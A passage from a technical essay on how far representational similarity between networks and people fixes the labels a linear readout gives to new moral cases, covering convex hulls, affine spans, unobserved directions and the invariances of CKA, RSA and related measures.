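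In the four-action network with w = (0.5, 0), every action is 2 from the boundary. The coin at (0.5, −2) is only about 1.8 from handing back the change, so it must be labeled honest. In the second network it is about 1.8 from keeping the change, so it must be labeled dishonest. A large margin keeps small displacements from changing the label in either network, but the two networks place the coin near different actions. K* determines which side of the boundary a new case falls on, whereas K and the labels determine only the size of the margin.

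Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, tested a vision network trained on 1,000 kinds of object on 1,000 new kinds. For each pair of new kinds, such as coatis and numbats, they averaged the network's representations of a few example images of each kind separately, then classified further images by which average was closer. This method is a linear readout, with w pointing from one average to the other.

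The readout's accuracy was 98.6 percent with five examples of each kind and 92.0 percent with one. On raw pixels or an untrained network, accuracy was about 50 to 65 percent. So the trained network's representations made it easy to separate images of animals it had not been trained to classify.

To explain this, Sorscher and colleagues treat the representations of each concept's examples as a cloud with roughly the shape of an ellipsoid. They derive the expected error on concept a, when the alternative is b, from a signal-to-noise ratio. Its main terms are

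SNR = ½ [ S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m ] / √[ 1/(D_a m) + O_b/m + O_a ],

and the error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this ratio. Here m is the number of examples per concept, and S is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds relative to the squared radius of a's cloud. R_a and R_b are the two radii, and D_a is the effective number of directions over which examples of a vary. O_a and O_b measure how far each cloud's variation lies along the line between the centres.

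Greater distance between the clouds reduces error, and so does higher dimension. A cloud of a given size that spreads over more directions has less of its spread along the readout direction. With S = 0.25, one example per concept, equal radii and no overlap, raising D_a from 25 to 100 cuts the predicted error from about 27 percent to about 11 percent. More examples also help, but the O_a term doesn't shrink with m, so if examples of a concept vary mainly along the line towards the other concept, this readout will keep making errors however many examples it receives.

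*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies the same theory to relational rules that are new to a network, and reports that the theory predicts the error accurately. But the properties are hard to adjust separately. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* reports that as the average separation between concepts increased across brain regions and network layers, dimension tended to fall and overlap tended to rise.

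There are two reasons not to read the high accuracy as support for an inference from matched similarities. The readout received labelled examples of every new concept, so it learned each concept rather than extending an old one. Its test images also showed the same kinds of animal as its examples. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) states a similar assumption, that using separate images for averaging and testing has a negligible effect in large samples if both sets come from the same distribution.

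Transfer from some conditions to others is harder. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call successful transfer of this kind cross-condition generalisation in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. A hidden context determined the right response to each image and whether that response earned a reward, and the context switched without warning. After experiencing the switch with one or more images, the monkeys did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen in the new context.

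To look for a neural basis for this, the researchers trained a linear readout to identify the context under some conditions, such as when a correct response earned a reward, and tested it under the others. A readout can identify the context in every training condition and still fail this test. If each condition has a random position in a large enough space, a linear readout trained on all the conditions can separate the contexts perfectly, but one trained on half of them performs at chance on the rest.

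Transfer works if the same direction separates the two contexts under both sets of conditions. The four actions have this property for honesty. Returning a wallet differs from keeping it by (4, 0), and handing back change also differs from keeping it by (4, 0). A readout trained only on wallets will therefore classify the change actions correctly. If the second difference were (0, 4), the readout would give both change actions the same score.

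Bernardi and colleagues found high cross-condition generalisation for several variables in the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex. Linear readouts could also recover many other groupings of the same conditions, so parallel directions need not make a representation inflexible. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* reports a difference between two monkeys. In one, a readout could identify the current rule from neural activity shortly after a cue appeared, but it performed only at chance across conditions. In the other, the rule generalised better than any other variable.

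Whether two coding directions are parallel depends on inner products between items from both sets of conditions. A match over wallet actions alone says nothing about whether the honesty direction for wallets will also serve for change. Once researchers include actions of both kinds in the comparison, K does settle it for those actions, since

(x₁ − x₃)·(x₂ − x₄) = K₁₂ − K₁₄ − K₃₂ + K₃₄.

With the actions in the order of the original table, this gives 3 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 16. Both differences have length 4, so the cosine between them is 1.

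Even a perfectly regular geometry may not be enough for a linear readout to get new cases right. Lippl and Stachenfeld study items made of components, such as a shape and a colour, where the similarity of two items depends only on how many components they share. For two components, they prove that the minimum-norm readout must score a new combination by adding a value for the first component to a value for the second. The score can be wrong even when the correct answer is itself a sum. In one example, each component has a hidden number, the target is the total, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one number is zero. The readout fits the training pairs exactly but predicts only two-thirds of the right total for new pairs, so 2 plus 3 comes out as about 3.3. This happens because the representation also encodes each pairing of components, and the fitting rule puts some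 weight on the training pairings, which doesn't help with an unseen pair.

A further test used three components, one of which indicated which of the other two determined the answer. On the hardest version, the theoretical models got either all of the new combinations right or all of them wrong, depending on how strongly the representation encoded single components relative to pairs, so small differences in geometry could reverse all of these answers. Deep networks trained on image versions of the task did worse than chance on the hardest version, apparently because the first component alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers.

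These readouts cannot solve some tasks. Suppose A and C belong to one group, D and F belong to another, and the readout has to decide whether the two items in a new pair belong to the same group. It should give positive scores to (A, C) and (D, F), and negative scores to (A, F) and (D, C). But if each score is the sum of one value for the first item and one for the second, the first two scores must have the same total as the last two. A person who had learned that A goes with B and B with C could infer that A goes with C. A minimum-norm readout of such a representation would fail on at least one of the four pairs, even if its K, K* and training labels were identical to the person's.

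## Which new cases a labelled sample decides: interpolation, extrapolation and the span

Suppose a person and a network place every item at the same point, new items included, so that K and K* both match. They agree on the labels of the sampled items, and each uses a linear readout, so only their readouts can differ. For some new cases, every linear readout that fits the labels gives the same verdict, so the two systems must agree. For other new cases, readouts that fit the labels can give different verdicts, so the systems may disagree.

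If a single cut-off divides cold temperatures from warm ones, and 10°C is labelled cold and 20°C warm, then 30°C must be warm even though it lies outside the labelled range. A temperature of 15°C lies inside the range but could be either. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) observes that for any three points on a line with a cut-off between the classes, one label always follows from the other two. If all three labels are the same, the middle one follows from the outer two. Otherwise the middle point shares its label with one of the ends, and that end's label follows from the other two.

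### Hulls and spans

With more than one dimension, "inside the range" needs a definition. Let the sampled items lie at points s₁, …, sₙ, and consider weighted sums

x = c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ, where the weights sum to one.

The convex hull of the sample contains every x that can be written as a weighted sum of the sample points, where the weights add up to one and none is negative. The affine span also allows negative weights. For two points, the hull is the segment between them and the span is the whole line through them. For three points that aren't on one line, the hull is a triangle and the span is the plane that contains it.

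Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, give the usual definitions. Interpolation is prediction for a point in the hull, including its edge, and extrapolation is prediction for any other point. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) keeps "extrapolation" for points outside the hull but in the span, and calls prediction outside the span "hyperpolation". The distinction is useful because a labelled sample can decide cases of extrapolation, in this narrower sense, but never cases of hyperpolation.

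The reason is a simple property of linear readouts. If the weights sum to one, then

f(c₁s₁ + … + cₙsₙ) = c₁f(s₁) + … + cₙf(sₙ).

The constant b causes no trouble, because it appears n times with weights that add up to one.

### When the sample forces a label

Let P be the sampled items with positive labels and N those with negative labels, and assume at least one linear readout scores everything in P above zero and everything in N below zero. The sample forces a positive label on a new point x if every such readout scores x above zero. This happens exactly when the hull of P intersects the hull of N ∪ {x}.

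To see why, suppose first that the two hulls share a point z. Since z is a weighted average of positives, every fitting readout gives it a positive score. But z is also a weighted average of the negatives and x. The negatives have negative scores, so z's score can be positive only if x has some weight in that average and a positive score.

Now suppose that the two hulls don't meet. A flat surface then fits in the gap between them. The readout with that surface as its boundary labels the whole sample correctly and scores x below zero, so the sample doesn't force a positive label. The test for a forced negative label swaps the roles of P and N. If the sample forces neither label, the case is open.

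El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, show how to compute whether a labelled sample decides a new case x. They add x to the sample as a positive and check whether any linear readout still fits, then do the same with x as a negative. If a readout fits both times, the case is open. Standard algorithms do each check quickly. They also prove that no method that guarantees no errors can answer more cases than a classifier that answers only when the sample forces a label.

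We can describe the forced region by rearranging the equation for z. If z = (1 − γ)n + γx, where n is a weighted average of the negatives, then

x = z + t(z − n), with t = (1 − γ)/γ ≥ 0.

If we draw a straight line from n to z and extend it past z, every point from z onwards must be positive. The forced positive region is therefore the hull of the positives together with every point that lies behind it as seen from some point in the hull of the negatives.

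A sample therefore never forces a label outside its affine span. If the sample forces the label of x, then x equals (1 + t)z − tn by the formula, and these weights sum to one, so x lies in the span. This can also be shown directly. If x lies outside the span, there is a linear function u that is zero on every sampled item and 1 at x. Adding a multiple of u to a fitting readout leaves all the sampled scores unchanged, and the right multiple gives x any score.

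### A four-point example

Suppose a labelled sample has two positives at (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and two negatives at (−1, 0, 0) and (−2, 1, 0). Their third coordinates are all zero, so their span is the plane x₃ = 0. Four new cases cover the main possibilities.

| New case | In the hull? | In the span? | Label | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0, 0) | No | Yes | Forced positive | (1, 0, 0) is halfway between it and (−1, 0, 0) |
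| (0, 0.2, 0) | Yes | Yes | Open | x₁ + 0.1 scores it 0.1; x₁ − 0.1 scores it −0.1 |
| (0, 5, 0) | No | Yes | Open | x₁ + 0.5x₂ scores it 2.5; x₁ − 0.5x₂ scores it −2.5 |
| (3, 0, 1) | No | No | Open | x₁ scores it 3; x₁ − 4x₃ scores it −1 |

Every readout in the last column labels the four sampled points correctly. The halfway relation makes the score of (3, 0, 0) equal to 2f(1, 0, 0) − f(−1, 0, 0), which is positive because f(1, 0, 0) is positive and f(−1, 0, 0) is negative.

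Extrapolation and underdetermination are therefore different notions. In this example, the hull is a trapezium, with the positives at the ends of one slanted side and the negatives at the ends of the other. Every point strictly between those two sides is open, even though it lies within the hull, because a boundary can run right alongside either side. The forced positive region is an infinite wedge that starts at the positives' side and extends away from the hull, so classifying almost any point in it requires extrapolation.

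### How much a sample usually forces

Wynn and colleagues gave their learner feedback on 25 actions. Twenty-five points span at most 24 dimensions, so in a representation with, say, 768 coordinates, almost any further action will fall at least slightly outside the span. Strictly speaking, yes-or-no labels for those 25 actions would not determine the label of any action outside the span.

An open case is less of a problem when it lies only slightly outside the span of the labelled sample. Starting from the readout x₁, a negative score for (3, 0, 1) requires a weight below −3 on the third coordinate, while a negative score for (3, 0, 0.01) requires a weight below −300. Both cases are open, but the second is a problem only if tiny differences along that coordinate matter enormously.

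An open case need not be difficult. In a two-dimensional example from El-Yaniv and Wiener, the positives lie along one arc and the negatives along another, with the arcs bulging towards each other. Between two neighbouring sampled positives, the arc bulges past the straight line joining them, so a boundary can separate any new point there from the sampled positives. The probability that the sample forces the next point's label is zero, however many labels the learner receives, even though a boundary down the middle of the gap would classify every point correctly. For data from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds, they show that the guaranteed share of forced labels approaches 100 percent as the sample grows, though the guarantee weakens quickly as dimensions are added.

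A labelled sample always leaves open the cases close to the true boundary, which are often the ones where people most want guidance. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove that such cases stay open for boundaries through the origin. If the readout has a constant term b, changing b by less than the smallest absolute score in the sample keeps every sampled label but shifts the boundary, which changes the labels of a strip of new points.

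A forced label doesn't depend on where the new case comes from. Balcan and colleagues point out that their guarantee still applies when the training and test data occupy regions that don't overlap. Average error rates from the training distribution carry no such guarantee. A developer could rely on a forced label in unfamiliar circumstances, provided that the concept has a flat boundary in that space and the sampled labels are correct.

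Both conditions are hard to meet for moral judgments. If some labels may be wrong, we have to admit readouts that misclassify a few sampled items, and the forced region shrinks. If we allow one error in the four-point example, x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 becomes admissible. It misclassifies (1, 0, 0) and gives (3, 0, 0) a score of −1, so even the label of (3, 0, 0) is no longer forced.

The sample also needs negative examples. Positive examples alone force a positive label only inside their own hull, because without negatives there are no shadows. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that must never label a negative item positive but may miss a small fraction of the positives. In two or more dimensions, such a learner can't learn linear classifiers from positive examples alone. It can if it may also ask for the labels of cases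 it chooses, though the number of examples or questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions. A collection of approved conduct therefore decides much less about new cases than the same collection plus some well-chosen examples of rejected conduct.

### Ratings and curved boundaries

Ratings contain more information than yes-or-no labels. Any point in the span is a weighted sum of the sampled items, and if people's ratings are exactly linear in the representation, its rating is the same weighted sum of the sampled ratings. If the four points, in the order given above, have ratings of 1, 2, −1 and −2, the only possible readout in the plane is f = x₁, so the case at (0, 5, 0) must get 0. If the ratings are 1, 2.5, −1 and −1.5, it must get 2.5. Both sets of ratings correspond to the same yes-or-no labels, which leave this case open. Ratings also don't determine scores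 outside the span, so (3, 0, 1) can still have any score.

Real ratings are noisy, and the noise can affect predictions much more outside the hull than inside it. If we fit the readout by least squares, an error of up to 0.1 in each rating shifts the prediction for (0, 0.2, 0) by at most 0.1, because that prediction is a weighted average of the ratings. The prediction for (0, 5, 0) is 2.5 times the sum of the ratings at (2, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, 0), minus twice the sum of the other two, so the same errors can shift it by up to 0.9. The second prediction is therefore much less reliable with real ratings, even though exact ratings would determine both.

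All this assumes flat boundaries. If the readout can be nonlinear, the sample doesn't decide even the cases in the convex hull of the positives. The readout x₁ − 8x₂(1 − x₂) agrees with x₁ on all four sampled points, because x₂ is 0 or 1 at each of them. But it scores (1.5, 0.5, 0), the midpoint of the two positives, at −0.5. Without some restriction on the readout, a finite sample decides only the cases it contains. Requiring concepts to be convex would exclude the readout above, but it might not pick the right boundary.

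### Is all learning in high dimensions extrapolation?

Balestriero and colleagues argue that neural networks hardly ever interpolate, contrary to the common view that they interpolate well and extrapolate badly. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, this is roughly 11 trillion.

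Balestriero and colleagues then tested real images, using a network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) that represents each picture with 512 coordinates. When they used 10 of those coordinates, about 90 percent of ImageNet's test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 coordinates the figure was 26 percent, and with 30 it was 1 percent. They conclude that, since such networks perform very well, being outside the hull is a poor indicator of performance and the field needs better geometric definitions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions even new examples from the training distribution require extrapolation, because most of the volume lies near the edge.

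Even if images vary in only a few meaningful ways, new ones can still fall outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation. They drew points from a curve that winds through many dimensions, though a single number is enough to give a point's position along it. New points on the curve still usually fell outside the hull. How often this happened depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the whole curve. When the data stayed within a flat four-dimensional space, adding further dimensions around it made no difference.

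Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the calculations but thinks they use the wrong space. If two neurons are each most active for a different value of some stimulus, their pair of activities traces a curve as the stimulus moves from one value to the other. The intermediate points are between the ends on the stimulus scale, but in the space of activities they lie off the straight line joining the ends, and so outside the hull of those two points.

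To find a scale of that kind in real networks, he trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress the 128 activities of a classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct the activities from them. For handwritten digits and small photographs, eight or even four numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed spaces, nearly all test images lay in the hull of the training images.

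He doesn't think the hull is the right criterion there either. With 16 numbers, only about half of the test images lay inside it, so he could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor than hull membership of whether the network would be right, although one of the weaker sets of networks didn't fit this pattern on some distance measures. The networks did well on points just outside the hull that had close neighbours, and badly on points inside it that lacked them.

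This is decent evidence about accuracy on familiar kinds of image, but it doesn't mean that the training labels force the test labels. The compression is nonlinear, so a flat boundary in the original 128 coordinates is generally curved in the compressed space. The network's readout is linear in the original coordinates, so the forced-label test has to use those coordinates too. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defends the use of the hull on similar grounds, arguing that interpolation can't explain a classification outside the training set's hull, whether in pixel space or in feature space.

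Engineers who optimise a design using a fitted model have also sometimes used the hull as a safety limit, allowing only designs inside the hull of the training data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces this practice to 1994 and suggests, in light of Balestriero and colleagues' findings, that it may be too conservative. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) objects that hull membership is all or nothing, although a prediction close to the hull may be trustworthy, and proposes a graded penalty based on the affine span instead. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that the hull may not track the real difficulty of a prediction, but that points outside it are usually harder for models to predict.

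Much of the disagreement is over what "extrapolation" should mean. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) judges that both sides are probably right, because most predictions lie outside the hull but close to the lower-dimensional surface the data lie on. It adds that networks probably do badly away from that surface. None of these measurements counts how many labels the training data force, since the data can leave a label open inside the hull and force one outside it. The greater worry with a novel moral case is that it may differ from the sample in a way that no labelled case does.

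### Directions absent from the training data

A classifier still gives such a case a label. *Over-parameterization* (2022) emphasises that a trained model divides up its whole domain, including regions with no training data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) explains how models classify test images outside the hull by how their decision boundaries extend beyond it. So how a network treats a new direction depends on how it was built and trained, and for simple networks we can work this out exactly.

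Braun and colleagues do so for their two-layer linear networks, in which W₁ maps the input to the hidden layer and W₂ maps the hidden layer to the output. They divide the input space into three parts. Relevant directions vary in the training inputs and affect the targets. Irrelevant directions vary in the training inputs without affecting the targets. Unobserved directions are at right angles to every training input. (These networks have no constant term, so the observed part is the span through the origin, whose weights needn't sum to one.)

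All the networks considered reach the lowest possible training error. This determines their output for relevant directions and makes it zero for irrelevant ones, because changes in those directions make no difference in the training data. For unobserved directions, the output depends on what training keeps small besides the error.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden response to unobserved directions | Output for unobserved directions |
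| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | Nothing | Free | Free |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Free within limits | Zero |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity on the training inputs, plus size of W₂ | Free | Free |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Zero | Zero |

The penalty in the third row is strict enough to fix the similarity matrix of the training items, but it doesn't restrain the weights in unobserved directions. It counts hidden activity only on the training inputs, which have no component in those directions. Two networks trained with this penalty can therefore have identical hidden similarities and outputs on the training data, yet respond in opposite ways to an input in a new direction.

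Noise has similar effects. Random input noise pushes inputs into unobserved directions, where any response adds error, so robustness to input noise favours the least-squares solutions. Robustness to weight noise favours the minimum representation-norm solutions, which leave the response to the new direction unconstrained.

Braun and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks on handwritten digits, then changed the weights for directions that the training images never used. The changes did not increase the error on ordinary test images, but they did when noise was added to the inputs. A test set from the same source as the training data may therefore provide no information about these weights.

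The linear readouts from the previous sections behave similarly. A minimum-norm readout has no weight at right angles to the sample, so it gives (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 0) the same score. So does a readout trained by gradient descent from zero weights on fixed representations. If the weights start elsewhere, the part at right angles to the sample keeps its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it, so the response to a new direction comes from random initial values or earlier training.

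### When ignoring a new direction is the wrong verdict

Suppose the four points in the sample are everyday actions, labelled positive if they are acceptable. The first coordinate is honesty and the third is how much danger the action creates for someone else. None of the sampled actions puts anyone in danger. The new case at (3, 0, 1) is truthfully telling a violent man where his former partner is hiding.

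The minimum-norm readout scores this answer at 3, the same as an equally honest one that endangers nobody. Most people would judge it wrong, and the readout x₁ − 4x₃ also classifies it as wrong, though the two readouts agree on every sampled action. The representation encodes the danger, so the error comes from the minimum-norm readout, which gives danger no weight.

The minimum-norm readout assigns a weight of zero in two different situations. The sample may contain many actions that differ in some respect, such as the day of the week, without any effect on their acceptability, which is evidence that the weight should be zero. Or the respect may never vary in the sample, which then contains no evidence either way. Nobody could tell from the weight alone which situation produced it.

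Among the networks that fit the original data as well as possible, Braun and colleagues look for those with the lowest error on a second dataset. They prove that these networks correct the least-squares network by using the unobserved directions to remove as much of its error on the new data as possible. In the example, suppose that the sampled ratings are 1, 2, −1 and −2 and that people rate the new case at −1. The original readout gives 3, so the error is 4. Since the new case has a danger coordinate of 1, the weight on danger has to be −4, which could not have been worked out from the original ratings.

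Zero is still a reasonable default, because most of the ways in which new situations differ from old ones are morally irrelevant, and if a new feature is as likely to count for an action as against it, zero is the best single guess. But a best guess can be very uncertain. Ridge regression gives the same predictions as assuming, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The sample doesn't change that assumption for a direction in which its cases never vary. The readout gives (3, 0, 1) a score of 3 whether the standard deviation of that distribution is 1 or 4, but if the other weights are treated as known, the chance that the correct score is negative is about 0.1 percent in the first case and about 23 percent in the second.

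People don't start from this neutral assumption, because they already know from experience outside any researcher's sample that danger counts against an action. A language model's training data also includes a great deal about violence, so a direction missing from the comparison sample may be well represented there. The model may well weigh danger much as people do. But the similarity match and the agreement on four safe actions can't establish this, because both would look the same if the model gave danger no weight.

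Adding one labelled case with some danger in it can bring the new case into the span without settling it. If people reject an action at (1, 0, 1), the new case at (3, 0, 1) lies in the span, but the readouts x₁ − 2x₃ and x₁ − 4x₃ both fit all five labels and give it scores of 1 and −1. Exact ratings for all five cases would settle it. If the added action were rated −3, for example, the weight on danger would have to be −4.

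Someone has to think of danger before asking for that rating. Even if nobody does, researchers could calculate how far each new case lies from the span of the labelled ones, which requires no new labels, and ask people about the cases that lie furthest out. This only works if the representation captures the new feature. If it places the dangerous disclosure at (3, 0, 0), the calculation would not flag that case.

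## What similarity scores leave free

So far the two systems have had exactly the same inner products, at least for the sampled items. Researchers who compare a network with people rarely establish such an exact match. They report a similarity score, and every such score stays the same under some changes to a representation, called the measure's invariances. If a readout fitted after one of these changes gives different verdicts, two systems can disagree even when their similarity score is perfect.

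### The invariances of common measures

The last column of the table assumes that the change applies to both sampled and new items, and that a researcher then refits the readout to the same labels.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | Readouts that keep their verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal inner products | Rotation and reflection | Ridge, minimum-norm, maximum-margin |
| Procrustes distance, after centring and rescaling | Rotation, reflection, shift, common change of scale | The same three, if the constant is unpenalised and any penalty is rescaled |
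| Linear CKA | As for Procrustes | As for Procrustes |
| CCA | Shift and any invertible linear map | Unpenalised least squares, if the sample spans the space; all forced labels |
| Pearson RSA | Any increasing linear change to the dissimilarities | No linear readout in general; nearest-neighbour rules |
| Spearman RSA | Any change that keeps the dissimilarities in order | As for Pearson RSA |
| Odd-one-out accuracy, unfitted | Any change that keeps the most similar pair in every triplet | None in general |
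| Odd-one-out accuracy, after fitting a linear map | Nearly any invertible linear map of the network's representations | As for CCA |

Linear CKA's formula removes shifts and changes of scale. A rotation R doesn't change the score either, because (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ, as *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) explains. Procrustes distance and linear CKA therefore have the same perfect matches, and differ only in how they score imperfect ones.

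A readout may need refitting even when CKA is 1. If we rotate the invented network's four actions by 90 degrees, CKA with the original is still 1. But the old honesty readout, w = (1, 0), now scores both wallet actions −1 and both change actions +1, so it separates wallets from change. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) makes the same point about trained networks. Their later layers depend on the orientation of the activations, and most rotations ruin performance without affecting CKA.

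### A perfect RSA score with a concept missing

RSA can miss a difference on the sample itself. Consider four actions: telling a friend the truth, lying to a friend, telling a kidnapper the truth about where his victim is hiding, and lying to the kidnapper. Most people would accept the truth to the friend and the lie to the kidnapper, and reject the other two.

Suppose one network places the four actions at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Actions that share either the listener or the truthfulness are at adjacent corners, and the two acceptable actions are at opposite corners, 1.414 apart. In another network the sides are also 1, but both diagonals are 1.1. We can construct this arrangement by shrinking the square until its diagonals are 1.1 and then raising one pair of opposite corners by 0.628, which brings the sides back to 1.

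In both networks, four of the six dissimilarities are 1, and the other two, the diagonals, are equal and larger than 1. Spearman's correlation between the two lists of dissimilarities is therefore 1. Pearson's is also 1, because each list contains only two different values and they occur in the same places.

But the acceptable actions in the square are at opposite corners, so no linear readout can separate them from the other pair, as with the wallet and change actions. In the second network, a boundary halfway up, at a height of 0.314, separates the two pairs. Only the second network can express the moral distinction with a linear readout, even though RSA gives the two networks a perfect match.

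Linear CKA does register the difference, at about 0.91. That is below 1, but it would be easy to take for a close match.

The same thing can happen with any set of items. If each item gets its own extra coordinate, equal to a nonzero t for that item and zero for all the others, every squared distance between two items rises by 2t². The old and new squared distances therefore have Pearson and Spearman correlations of 1. Odd-one-out choices based on inner products don't change either, because they use only inner products between different items. But the similarity matrix changes from K to K + t²I, which always has an inverse, so a linear readout can produce any labelling of the sample.

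The effect on new cases is milder. If a new item has its own private coordinate, its similarities to the sampled items stay the same, and the minimum-norm readout gives it the score K*ᵀ(K + t²I)⁻¹y, which is the ridge formula with λ = t². The difference that RSA does not detect here is equivalent to changing the penalty strength, which may or may not move the boundary much.

### Stretching an axis

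CCA has a more basic problem with small samples. Kornblith and colleagues point out that no statistic invariant to invertible linear maps can measure meaningful similarity between representations with more dimensions than data points. An invertible linear map can send any set of linearly independent points to any other such set of the same size. With 25 actions and 768 coordinates, CCA will therefore almost always find a perfect match, even between two tables of random numbers.

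CKA has a weaker form of this problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses an earlier finding that the standard estimate approaches 1 for unrelated random data as coordinates increasingly outnumber items. With p independent normal coordinates and n items, the score is roughly p/(p + n), which is about 0.94 for 768 coordinates and 50 actions. RSA largely avoids this because it leaves out the diagonal of the table. Corrected CKA estimates avoid it too, so a high CKA on a small sample means little unless the researchers say which estimate they used.

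Plenty of data solves the problem of spurious matches, but the invariance still allows verdicts on new items to differ. For example, a minimum-norm readout without a constant, fitted to one labelled item at (1, 1) with a target of 1, has weights w = (0.5, 0.5) and scores a new item at (1, −3) as −1. Stretching the first axis threefold for every item moves the labelled item to (3, 1) and the new one to (3, −3). The refitted readout has weights w = (0.3, 0.1) and scores the new item as +0.6.

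After the stretch, the readout (1/6, 1/2) still gives the labelled item 1 and the new item −1. But its squared length is about 0.28, compared with 0.1 for (0.3, 0.1), so minimum-norm fitting no longer selects it. An invertible linear map preserves the set of readouts that fit the labels, and therefore every forced label from the previous section. But it can change which of those readouts minimum-norm fitting selects, and that determines the label of an open case.

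Nine identical copies of the first neuron have the same effect as stretching its coordinate threefold, since the inner products then count that coordinate nine times. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) treats duplicated and unequally scaled features as incidental differences between networks that solve the same task, and notes that duplication alone can drive linear CKA towards zero. This sensitivity is a drawback for testing whether two networks have found the same solution, but it is useful for predicting how penalised readouts will extend a few labels, because duplication changes how they do so.

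Some measures have even broader invariances. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) prefers mutual information to CKA for detecting symmetries, because mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the outputs. In one of its tests, CKA drops after such a relabelling although no information has been lost. But an arbitrary relabelling can put neighbouring items far apart, and a linear readout trained on a few of them would then have little basis for classifying the rest. CKA's drop therefore seems more useful than mutual information's unchanged score for predicting concept boundaries.

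### Concepts carried by small differences

Linear CKA of exactly 1 rules out stretched axes, but scores just below 1 can hide a great deal. Suppose two systems arrange the items along the same directions, with variances a₁, a₂, … in one system and b₁, b₂, … in the other. Then

CKA = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √[ (a₁² + a₂² + …)(b₁² + b₂² + …) ].

Variance is the square of the spread, and the formula multiplies variances together, so a direction with a tenth of another's spread counts for one ten-thousandth as much.

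This explains the earlier pair of networks that had a CKA above 0.999 even though one didn't represent honesty at all. In the network that did, honesty had a variance of 1 and the object had a variance of 25, so dropping honesty changed the score by only 0.0008. For the same pair, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.039, on a range of 0 to 2 for rescaled representations. That is still small but much easier to notice.

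CKA's weighting is partly justified. A readout needs large weights to use a direction with little variance, so a penalty on the weights limits its use of such directions. But without a penalty, or with plenty of labels, a readout can use such a direction well. A concept like honesty may account for very little of the variation among sentences, which also differ in topic, length and style.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed this in the language model BERT. They deleted principal components, which are directions ordered by variance, from its last-layer activations, starting with the lowest-variance ones. After each deletion they measured the dissimilarity between the remaining representation and the original. They counted the change as detectable once this dissimilarity exceeded that between two copies of BERT trained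 from different random starting points.

With CKA, they had to delete 97 percent of the components before the change became detectable. By then, the accuracy of a linear readout that separated positive from negative sentiment had fallen from 80 percent to 63 percent, where guessing would score 50. Procrustes distance detected the change at about 85 percent of components, with accuracy at 70 percent. A weighted version of CCA detected it at about 55 percent, with accuracy at 75. (Weighted CCA failed a different test, in which it rated the same layer of two BERT models with different starting points as less alike than quite distant layers of a single model.)

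They then tested whether similarity on ordinary data predicts behaviour on unusual data, which is closer to the question about novel cases. They used 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs. But when the second sentence reused words from the first without following from it, their accuracy ranged from zero to nearly 60 percent.

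Ding and colleagues measured how much each copy's representations differed from the best copy's on ordinary sentences, then compared this with the gap between the two copies' accuracies on the trick sentences. The rank correlation was 0.57 for weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. So the representations contained some evidence of a difference that accuracy on ordinary sentences did not show.

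This result didn't hold up well in harder tests. When the initial training also varied, the correlations were at most about 0.24 on sentences with antonyms and 0.12 on sentences with numbers. For vision networks tested on corrupted photographs, they were 0.06 or less. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little to predict, so the results don't show that similarity is uninformative in general. But even though these networks had the same architecture and training data, the researchers could barely use similarity on familiar items to predict which networks would fail.

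### Low scores despite the same labels

CKA can also make systems look different when a single boundary works for both. If the invented network moves its representation of returning a wallet very far in the honest direction, the readout w = (1, 0) still labels all four actions correctly, but linear CKA with the original network falls towards 0.40.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general result about moving some of the items and leaving the rest where they are. If one item x out of n moves arbitrarily far in any direction, their formula gives a limit of

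CKA → ‖x‖² √D / [ (n − 1) M ],

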